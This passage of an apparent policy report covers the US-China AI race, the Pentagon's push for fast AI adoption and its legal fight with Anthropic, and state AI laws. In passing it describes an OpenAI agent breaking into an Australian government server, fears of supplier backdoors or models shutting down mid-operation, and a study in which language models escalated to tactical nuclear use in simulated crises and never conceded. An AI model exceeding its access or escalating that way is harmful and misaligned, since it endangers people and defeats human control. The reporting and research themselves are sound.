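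American politicians have overestimated a rival before, after Sputnik and Khrushchev's boasts about Soviet missiles. In August 1958 a US National Intelligence Estimate judged that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 by 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. President Eisenhower had good reason to doubt the gap because of photographs from secret U-2 flights, but he could not publish them.

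Satellites began to photograph Soviet territory in August 1960. In September 1961 a new intelligence estimate put the number of Soviet launchers at 10 to 25. Even that was too high, because the Soviet Union had 4 missiles, while the United States had 40. The 1958 figure of 500 was too high by a factor of more than 100. Although the United States was already ahead, it went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

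Secrecy let people believe what suited them. The Air Force wanted more missiles, and Kennedy wanted a campaign issue. Today, AI companies that want fewer rules and officials who want to beat China both gain if the public thinks the race is close. Chinese state newspapers gain too, because a close race makes China look good.

The comparison is weak in other respects. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models and test them, whereas nobody outside the Soviet Union could inspect a Soviet missile. Outsiders still don't know how many chips Chinese companies have, what their unreleased models can do, or how much help they get from the state. Satellites settled the missile question within about a year, but a photograph of a data center wouldn't show how capable its models are. Few people now say that the United States is behind, as many did in 1960. Secrecy can also hide a rival's strength as well as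 its weakness. In July 1949 the CIA thought mid-1953 the most probable date for the first Soviet atomic bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one the following month.

### The lead as a budget

A country can use some of its lead to slow down and take more care. Suppose the United States is eight months ahead and develops AI at three-quarters of its usual speed for two years. It makes 18 months' worth of its usual progress in that time. If China keeps up its full pace, it makes 24 months' worth, and the American lead shrinks from eight months to two.

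This assumes that China's pace does not depend on America's. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that today's gap matters less than what it would become if the United States slowed down. They divide Chinese progress into a homegrown part and a part that comes from the United States, through smuggled chips, espionage, copying and the use of American models as research tools.

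Suppose that half of China's progress comes from copying the leader, and that this half slows down when the leader does. China then runs at 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.75) = 0.875 of its usual speed, and makes 21 months of progress in two years. The United States makes 18, so it loses only three months of its lead and keeps five. In general,

months lost = T × (1 − s) × (1 − c),

where T is the length of the slowdown in months, s is the leader's speed as a fraction of normal and c is the share of the follower's progress that comes from copying.

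The same formula gives the time before the lead runs out at three-quarters speed:

| Lead at the start | If the follower copies nothing | If half its progress is copied |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 5 months | 20 months | 40 months |
| 8 months | 32 months | 64 months |

On these figures, an eight-month lead would be enough for a two-year slowdown even if China copied nothing. A five-month lead would be enough only if China copied a good deal, and a six-week lead would not be enough in either case. It therefore matters a great deal whether CAISI or the Artificial Analysis index is right.

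These calculations are only illustrative. A follower doesn't slow down as soon as the leader does, because it can keep learning from models that are already public. It also has less to copy as it gets closer. And if AI speeds up AI research, the last months of a lead may matter much more than the first. But Parrack argues that careful pacing might slow the United States little or not at all overall, in which case it would use up less of its lead than the example assumes.

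The formula also applies to speeding up. If the United States progressed 1.25 times as fast as usual for two years and China copied nothing, the American lead would grow by six months. If half of China's progress came from copying, the lead would grow by three months, because faster progress at American companies would also speed up China's.

### Is China a fast follower?

Some call China a fast follower, a country that advances largely by learning from, copying or stealing the leader's work. *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), a summary on a news site, compares the United States to a speedboat and China to a water skier, who slows down if the boat does. The summary also cites Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who attributes China's reliance on copying to its shortage of computing power.

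Much of the dispute is about distillation. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that the term now usually means training a weaker model on a stronger model's outputs, often collected through the same paid service ordinary customers use. Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories have stayed close by doing this on a large scale and by exploiting loopholes in export controls. Anthropic probably has good evidence, since it can see who uses its models. But it also competes with these laboratories and lobbies for tighter controls, and evidence that they copy doesn't show how much the copying helps.

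*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at Zyphra, an AI company that trains on other models' outputs, doubts that distillation helps so much. Developers use such outputs mostly to give a model a good start, and the big gains come later, when the model practises on problems whose answers a computer can check. China also has plenty of experts who could write training examples, but its laboratories prefer distillation because it is cheaper and easier. If that is right, cutting them off from American models would raise their costs and delay them somewhat, and the share of their progress that really depends on those models could be well under half.

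The public record does not settle how far the United States leads China. Since about autumn 2025, Chinese models have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index, even though American companies have more chips and data. scaling01 lists distillation as a possible reason, but it is also easier to reproduce known advances than to discover new ones, and Chinese companies may have concentrated on the skills that popular indexes measure.

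If copying does matter, whether regulation helps China depends on what the regulation requires. A rule that made American companies guard their model weights, check who their customers are and block bulk collection of their models' outputs would slow China more than the United States. In the example above, if better security stopped half the copying, China would run at 0.5 + (0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.69, of its usual speed and make 16.5 months of progress in two years. The United States, still at three-quarters speed, would make 18 months of progress, so its lead would grow from 8 months to 9.5.

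That case is optimistic because it assumes that Chinese developers find nothing to replace what they lose. Security also has drawbacks. Customer checks drive away some honest buyers, and a company that doesn't release its best model, so that others can't copy it, also keeps the public from knowing what the model can do. A rule that only required months of extra testing would slow American companies without protecting anything from theft, though it would also delay Chinese laboratories from starting to distill the new model. So Johnson's claim that a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead is more plausible than the broader claim that any serious regulation would.

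### What Chinese officials and experts say

Chinese officials publicly reject the idea of an AI race. When American executives called for a slowdown, the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper efforts to govern AI. Xin Qiang of Fudan University warned that a winner-takes-all approach would make it harder to agree on common rules. Both statements appear in Chen Qingrui (2026), *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, an article in the state-run Global Times.

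The same newspaper's experts were just as suspicious of the Americans who wanted to slow down. Amodei had said that democracies should slow down only as much as they could without losing their lead, and had asked for tighter controls on chips. Ma Jihua, a technology analyst, told Qi that American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". Global Times chooses experts who support the government's line, so their agreement is no surprise. Their suspicion is still reasonable, because it would be hard to tell from Beijing whether someone who proposed slowing down while cutting off China's supply of chips was afraid of AI or of China.

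China regulates AI and introduced a major set of rules in 2021. In 2026 President Xi Jinping called for strong regulation and oversight at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, and China's ambassador to the United Nations asked for a "consensus-based global governance framework". Statements like these commit China to little. A September 2026 article by Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, is more interesting because he runs China's main civilian intelligence agency. He called for "healthy and orderly development" of AI behind a "comprehensive security barrier". Hengesbaugh's *Why runaway AI development does not serve China's interests* quotes a machine-translated passage in which Chen asks for faster work on special laws covering AI research, development, use and supervision. Chen also wants the state to fully enforce its cybersecurity and counter-espionage laws.

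Hengesbaugh, a lawyer at the firm Baker McKenzie, takes this as a warning to Chinese developers. The Communist Party does not tolerate threats to its control, and a developer whose agent broke into a government server, as OpenAI's did in Australia, could expect severe punishment. This is a good reason to think Beijing wants AI it can control, but weaker evidence that it would accept slower progress. The crimes named in the passage are stealing data and spreading harmful information, and a government can punish both while urging its companies to catch up.

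Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not sign an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be prepared to threaten to throttle China to encourage a deal that binds both countries. If Salib is right, Trump and Johnson are probably right that China would refuse to slow down on terms designed to preserve the American lead. Chinese officials' public statements do not establish whether China would slow down on equal terms.

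## The Pentagon's push for speed and its dispute with Anthropic

A lead over China in AI gives the American military an advantage only if its forces use the AI. On January 9, 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the military to adopt AI much faster. (The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.) In his strategy, Department of War (2026), Hegseth describes military AI as a race for the foreseeable future and concludes that "speed wins".

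### What the strategy orders

Hegseth wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and he tells the department to make this a primary criterion when it buys AI. He also names seven projects that should set the pace for everyone else. One is developing AI agents for managing battles, including the "kill chain" (the steps from finding a target to striking it). Another, GenAI.mil, gives three million civilian and military staff access to leading models. Each project has one leader, who reports progress every month and had six months to give a first demonstration.

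Much of the strategy concerns the department's own rules. Hegseth lists testing, certification, security approvals, contracting and hiring among the "blockers", and he creates a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not written into law. Officials who refuse a request for data from the department's AI office have seven days to justify the refusal. Military exercises that don't use AI meaningfully face a budget review. In a speech covered in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said the department now treats barriers such as testing and evaluation as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

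Hegseth writes in the strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (that is, of models pursuing unintended aims). He doesn't estimate either risk, and which is greater surely depends on the use. His claim covers both a chatbot that interprets travel regulations and a model that picks targets. If the chatbot makes a mistake, somebody has to fill in a form again, and preventing that wouldn't justify years of certification. The stakes are much higher for a model that picks targets.

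The strategy requires measurements of how fast AI reaches users, how much they use it and what it does for their missions. The published text sets no target for accuracy or error rates, though its classified annexes might. Managers who have to report speed every month, but errors only when asked, will probably focus on speed.

The 30-day target also leaves little time to learn from the developer's tests. If a model card came as late as Google's for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the Pentagon would have roughly a week left to read it, repeat any worrying tests and deploy the model.

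### Fewer independent testers

Hegseth had already cut the office best placed to object. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees tests of whether weapons work in realistic conditions, with ordinary troops using them. Congress created the post in 1983, partly because it did not trust the armed services to judge weapons they wanted to buy. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and end its contractor support. He said the office duplicated work done elsewhere, and the department expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year.

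The cut affected the people who check the work of the army, navy and air force test organisations and report to Congress. The services kept those organisations, so military testing as a whole did not halve. A statute still requires operational testing of a major weapon before full production. But a language model that arrives as a software update may well fall outside that statute. The rules for it would then be mostly department policy, which the new board can waive.

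The department's main rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, is also policy. It does not ban these weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, as well as rigorous testing and a senior review for many systems. A later secretary could change the directive without asking Congress. This became important in the dispute with Anthropic because "lawful" use can mean whatever current policy allows.

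### The case for a military edge

A ballistic missile can arrive within minutes of its launch, which is too little time for a committee to decide whether to shoot it down. In a large attack, software has to do much of the sorting of incoming threats. Armed forces accepted this for missile defence decades ago, and supporters of faster AI adoption think the same reasoning now applies to much more of war. For example, a mobile launcher may stay in one place for half an hour, so a headquarters that needs six hours to turn a satellite image into a strike will attack after the launcher has moved.

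AI also lets fewer people do the work of a military headquarters. A team of 20 can move every night, which makes it harder to find and bomb than a headquarters with thousands of staff. An opponent that expects its forces to be found and struck quickly has less reason to start a war. Better software might also distinguish a tank from a bus more reliably than a tired analyst does, which would spare civilians as well as soldiers.

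Opponents are adopting AI as well. China's military plans for what it calls "intelligentized" warfare, and both Russia and Ukraine put AI guidance in drones. Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for research, said in GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* that "speed defines victory in the AI era". Michael's side can also argue that the best way to test a system is to give it to soldiers, who find faults in days that laboratory testing would miss for years.

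The argument is weakest on deterrence. A state that fears losing its missiles within minutes may fire them first. Speed can therefore discourage a planned attack but also make an accidental war more likely. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether the targets include nuclear forces.

### Maven, Ukraine and Iran

Project Maven has put these ideas into practice since 2017, when the Pentagon began using AI to find objects in drone video. Google left the project after employees protested in 2018, and Palantir now supplies the main software. The software combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence, marks possible targets and helps officers match them with weapons.

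Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University studied how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven. In a 2024 report, she wrote that a targeting cell of about 20 people could match one that had needed more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. Even if that estimate is off by a factor of ten, the gain is huge. But she was comparing peacetime exercises with a war, and other equipment had also improved since the invasion. Nobody timed two teams on the same targets, one with Maven and one without.

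Bloomberg reported the same year that one targeting officer could approve 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it, or one every 45 seconds instead of every two minutes. That is an improvement only if the 75 seconds saved used to go to unimportant tasks, like copying coordinates between systems, rather than to questioning the target. According to Corps figures that Bloomberg also reported, people correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 percent of the time, and under 30 percent in snow. Newer versions are probably better, but at the time the evidence for Maven's speed was much stronger than the evidence for its accuracy.

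The figures from Ukraine are more impressive but concern a much narrower task. Radio jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot in the last few hundred metres. With AI guidance, the pilot picks the target and the drone finishes the flight alone. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that this raised the share of drones that hit their target from between 10 and 20 percent to around 70 to 80 percent, and that one or two drones could replace eight or nine. These claims are consistent, since an attacker needs about eight drones per hit at a 12 percent hit rate and between one and two at 75 percent. The figures are estimates from people close to the programmes rather than results of a controlled trial, but Ukrainian units buy what works and would soon notice if the guidance was ineffective.

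The evidence from the 2026 war with Iran consists mostly of claims. Fox News reported that the American military confirmed it was using "advanced AI tools" and said humans made the final decisions. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the region, said the tools reduced work that took hours or days to seconds. His command said it struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. The strike count is weak evidence of AI's effect, because planners had prepared for a war with Iran for years and could have struck a ready-made list of targets without AI.

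On the first day of the war, a missile hit a girls' school in the Iranian town of Minab. Iranian officials said it killed more than 100 people. The New York Times reported in March that a preliminary American inquiry held US forces responsible and blamed outdated information about the site. That account does not show that AI chose the target. Still, faster software would not have corrected the outdated information and would have given people less time to notice the mistake.

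### Two uses that Anthropic refused

Until February 2026 Anthropic was one of the Pentagon's favoured suppliers. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the history, mostly from undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google and xAI received similar agreements that month, and OpenAI had received one in June.

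Anthropic let the military use Claude in ways it prohibited for ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack people without a human decision. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude or block uses that broke the rules.

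In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that surveillance law predates AI and could permit things lawmakers never imagined. Hegseth's January strategy then required standard "any lawful use" language in every AI contract within 180 days.

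The relationship worsened after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's part in a sensitive operation, and media reports in the court record identify the operation as the Maduro raid and the contractor as Palantir. Michael took the question as a sign that Anthropic might one day make its software stop working. Anthropic called this a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that he did not object to that use of Claude.

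On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said many other vendors had never raised them. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, Hegseth would either designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is dangerous and the second that the military needs it.

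Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for departments like the Pentagon. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. The war with Iran began the following day, while the military was still using Claude.

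### What OpenAI agreed to

Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the military's classified network (also mentioned in Tom's Hardware's *US judge sides with Anthropic*). OpenAI said it shared the two limits Anthropic had defended. But the contract passages it published allowed use for all lawful purposes, and barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law or department policy required human control. OpenAI said the contract held the Pentagon to those laws and policies as they stood at signing. It also kept its models in the cloud, under its own safeguards, rather than installing them on weapons. After criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added clearer language against domestic surveillance, and Altman admitted that the rushed announcement had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

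Amodei told his employees that the arrangement was "safety theater". He had just lost a customer to a rival, which is a reason to discount his judgment somewhat, but the contracts do differ in substance. Anthropic wanted to forbid autonomous killing whatever the law allowed. OpenAI's published terms forbid it only where an existing rule does, and Directive 3000.09 does not rule it out. OpenAI's technical controls may still be more effective in practice than a prohibition that Anthropic had no way to check.

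Other companies were also willing to work with the Pentagon. Before the break with Anthropic, Hegseth had announced plans to put xAI's Grok on classified and unclassified networks. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, by Annett and Giordano, cites this decision as a sign of the department's commitment to rapid adoption. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements for its classified networks with companies including OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Microsoft.

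Competition gave Hegseth much of his power in these talks. A supplier that refuses a term loses the contract, and if its rivals accept, the refusal changes little about what the military can do. The companies' safety frameworks have the same weakness. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case record, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, shows that employees of OpenAI and Google filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, though they signed it in their personal capacities.

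### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth made the formal designation on March 3, under two laws. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic sued in San Francisco and Washington on March 9. Later that month Lin temporarily blocked the designation challenged in San Francisco, though Semafor noted that the Pentagon remained free to choose other suppliers. On April 8 the appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other designation. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in how the military obtained AI during a war.

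| | Section 3252, passed in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can be a risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work, as the majority read the law |
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington |
| Final ruling | August 27, 2026: for Anthropic | September 25, 2026: for the Pentagon, by 2 to 1 |
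| Did the government punish speech? | Yes | No, it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |

Lin found that the government's entire written justification was a four-page memo by Michael. He had warned of hidden "backdoors" and said that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, alter or switch off a model once the military has it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that officials could no longer trust a company that criticised them in the press, and Lin ruled that this was retaliation for protected speech. She pointed out that the government was discussing working with Anthropic in sensitive areas on the company's new model, Mythos.

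The appeals court majority in Washington made a better argument than Michael's memo did. The majority reasoned that even if Anthropic cannot alter an installed model, it trains the next one, and the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The judges accepted that Anthropic's intentions were noble but held that they were irrelevant under the 2018 law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote in the opinion of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and cause important operations to fail (quoted in Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

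This concern is reasonable, but Hegseth's own strategy makes it worse. The military and its cloud suppliers test each new Claude model before approving it for operations, and those tests are the obvious way to detect any unwanted restriction a supplier has slipped in. If the department replaces its models within 30 days of every release, it depends more on its suppliers and has less time to check what they have changed.

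The reasoning also applies to every other supplier, since they all train their own models. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the May hearing Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" and Katsas worried that it was unpredictable. If those are reasons to exclude a product, Hegseth could hardly deploy any language model. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought the law required deliberately deceptive or subversive acts. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words suggest it had different threats in mind.

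The rulings conflict less than the headlines suggest. The appeals court said that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. The courts disagree about the Pentagon's motive, and there is some evidence for each view. Anthropic refused a term that the Pentagon had declared essential, which would be a normal reason to end a contract. But ordering thousands of unrelated companies to stop dealing with Anthropic goes far beyond that and looks much more like punishment.

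Michael said in early September that Anthropic was still a designated risk despite Lin's ruling, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked all the active judges of the Washington court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). As of the latest reports, from late November, the request was still pending and the designation under the 2018 law was in force. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

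### Who should decide?

The government argues that the armed forces should answer to the president, whom voters choose, and to the laws Congress writes on war and surveillance, rather than to Amodei, whom nobody elected. If every supplier could add its own moral conditions, a commander might have to consult a dozen contracts before using the equipment. Michael says that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the military would have to call them in real time to get an exception, which on the government's argument would be absurd during a missile attack. The Pentagon also denies that it wants to conduct mass surveillance or use weapons without human involvement, so in its view Anthropic was demanding a veto over things that would not happen.

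Anthropic answers that it never asked to approve operations. It offered a product with two published limits, said the military could go elsewhere, and promised to help it switch. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy. Amodei makes a strong point about surveillance. The government can legally buy a good deal of data on Americans' movements and habits. Until recently nobody had the staff to combine it all into a file on every citizen, but AI could do that without anyone breaking a law.

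Anthropic had a commercial stake in the dispute. It says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, but its refusal also brought good publicity, and Claude went to the top of Apple's chart of free apps that weekend. Anthropic also could not monitor compliance with the limits it wanted, so they would have protected the public less than its argument suggested. This weakens the government's case too, because a clause that nobody can enforce remotely gives little reason to fear that Claude will stop working in battle.

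The democratic argument works well against a supplier that interferes in operations, but much less well against one that declines to sell. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes, and the Pentagon chose one within hours. That freedom gives officials the control they say they need. It does not settle whether surveillance law is adequate, which Congress could decide but a contract between two interested parties cannot. Giving officials authority over a weapon also does not make it reliable.

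### When the Patriot shot down its own side

Anthropic's claim about reliability has a precedent in a much simpler system than a language model, the Patriot, an American air-defence missile that can identify and engage targets automatically. On March 23, 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. The computer had classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The plane's identification signal was probably not working. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they believed the computer and fired. A British inquiry found that the criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad.

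The Army then told crews to keep their launchers on standby. On April 2 another battery's screen showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. As Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None*, the crew made the launchers ready without meaning to fire, but the system was in automatic mode and fired anyway. It destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot, Nathan White. Between the two accidents, a Patriot radar had also locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired a missile at the radar.

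The Patriot did its main job well. A review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, counted all nine of its engagements with Iraqi ballistic missiles as successes. The other two of its eleven engagements hit friendly aircraft. The board explained how a good system could produce this result. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties past about 60 Patriot units, which gave the units millions of chances to make a mistake. If there were three million chances and the system misjudged a friendly aircraft once in a million times, it would still have made three such errors. A military that uses AI to process many more targets increases the number of chances for error in the same way.

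The Tornado case is also a warning about the promise that humans make the final decision, because a person did make the decision to fire. The board found that crews had learned to trust software in a largely automatic system, and a minute was not long enough to find a reason to doubt it. John Hawley, a psychologist who studied the shootdowns for the Army, later wrote that earlier tests had revealed problems with how the Patriot classified aircraft. The Army had not acted on those results. Cutting test staff and treating their objections as obstacles would seem to make it more likely that such problems go unfixed.

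### Language models in nuclear crises

The Patriot's designers could list the objects it had to recognise, but there is no such list for a nuclear crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted what its opponent would do, and chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. The actions were ranked on a scale from surrender up to a full strategic nuclear exchange, which had a value of 1,000. Some crises had a deadline and others were open-ended. To imitate accidents, the game sometimes made an action more severe than the model had intended.

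In about 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. All the models readily threatened nuclear attack but carried out the threats less often, and all-out nuclear war was rare. No model made even a symbolic concession when it was losing. The most any of them did to calm a crisis was to attack less violently. Payne suggests that training may have made escalation easier for the models to learn than giving in, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

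These results do not predict what would happen in a real war room. The models had only the information the game gave them, and no lives were at stake. Payne had no human players face the same crises, so the experiment can't show that people would have done better. Newer models have since replaced all three. No government has said that it wants a language model to make nuclear decisions. The more likely danger is that an officer with only a few minutes to choose will use a planning assistant that lists ten ways to strike back and no way to back down.

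Of the three models, GPT-5.2 changed most under time pressure. In open-ended crises it was so restrained that it kept losing. With a deadline approaching, it escalated sharply. Two of its games ended in all-out nuclear war after simulated accidents escalated the actions it had chosen, which were a final nuclear warning in one game and a wider nuclear campaign in the other. A tester who ran only the open-ended games would probably have approved it as the safest of the three.

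## The innovation argument and the fight over AI laws in the United States and Europe

Hegseth could waive many of his department's safeguards on his own authority, but a company that sells AI to the public has to wait for Congress, state legislatures or the European Union to change the rules. AI companies and their political allies have therefore spent two years trying to persuade legislators that regulation would do more harm than it prevents.

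### Four complaints about early rules

At a Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned other governments that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". The law professor Gilad Abiri quotes the speech in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) as an example of a doctrine he rejects. Five months later, the White House released *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), in which it told federal agencies to find and remove rules that hold AI back. "AI is far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage", the White House wrote in a line quoted by Construction Dive, and it applied this view to the states as well as the federal government.

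Vance and the White House were combining several complaints. The simplest is that delay costs people the benefits of AI, and sometimes their lives.

Opponents of AI laws also argue that compliance costs fall hardest on small firms. A $500,000 audit takes 10 percent of yearly revenue at a company with $5 million in sales, but 0.005 percent at one with $10 billion. Vance told his audience to be suspicious when a large incumbent asks for safety regulation. David Sacks later accused Anthropic of trying to frighten officials into rules that would hurt its smaller rivals. Anthropic does have an interest in such rules, but the accusation fits poorly with laws that apply only to the largest developers, including Anthropic.

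Companies also complain about having to follow fifty sets of state rules. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 AI measures that 38 states adopted in 2025. Obeying one of these measures rarely means breaking another, and a company can often follow the strictest version everywhere. But dealing with each state's definitions and filing system costs money even when the rules have similar aims.

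Finally, early rules may fix on the wrong target. The European Commission drafted the EU's AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models late in the process. Those rules presume that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common estimate of that number is

6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the weights in use at any moment and tokens are the pieces of text the model trains on. DeepSeek's V3 used 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24, a third of the threshold. So the model behind the 2025 panic over Chinese AI fell well below the line that was supposed to mark dangerous models. The Commission can designate a smaller model individually, but the number had aged badly within a year of the law taking effect.

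Only the complaint about delay is an objection to regulation itself. Legislators can address the others by exempting small firms, replacing state rules with a good federal one, and writing review dates into laws that may become outdated. The White House itself blamed the slow adoption of AI in fields like healthcare partly on distrust and a lack of clear standards for managing risk, and regulation is one way to build trust and set those standards.

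### Overriding the states

Pre-emption occurs when a federal rule overrides state laws on the same matter. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. The bill contained almost no federal rules to replace the state ones. Supporters said the United States would otherwise lose the AI race to China.

Forty state attorneys general from both parties objected, as did 17 Republican governors. In the Senate, Ted Cruz tied the ban to federal broadband money and tried to save the ban by shortening it to five years. His compromise failed, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. The margin exaggerates the opposition, since Cruz voted for removal after his compromise failed.

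In another attempt, the Action Plan, released three weeks later, directed agencies to consider a state's AI rules when handing out AI-related funds. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans were looking in November for another bill that could carry pre-emption. They again failed to pass it.

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over these laws, and the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered onerous. States with laws on the list could lose some broadband money. He also asked for a draft federal law that would leave some state rules in place, including those that protect children.

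A president cannot cancel a state law by order. Only Congress or a court can, and the courts may be unwilling to. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly penned pigs, although nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states. That decision makes it harder to challenge California's AI rules on the ground that they burden companies elsewhere.

In June 2026 two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed a draft bill that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years in exchange for federal oversight, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) complained that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". In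 July the two members and others introduced the part on frontier developers separately as the FRONTIER Act, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The act would require model cards, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers. Obernolte said it would give companies "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

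The proposed period of pre-emption had shrunk from ten years to three, and its supporters now had to accept federal rules in exchange, but Congress still did not pass pre-emption. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17. Cruz was by then negotiating a safety bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Senate Republican leader John Thune, according to LaCasse in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. By late September, the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing before the elections concerned electricity bills, and News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) called it relatively toothless.

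### After the November elections

The Democrats then won both houses. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a client note from the law firm WilmerHale, reported 256 Democrats to 169 Republicans in the House and 55 to 44 in the Senate, with a few races unsettled. The new Congress convenes in January 2027.

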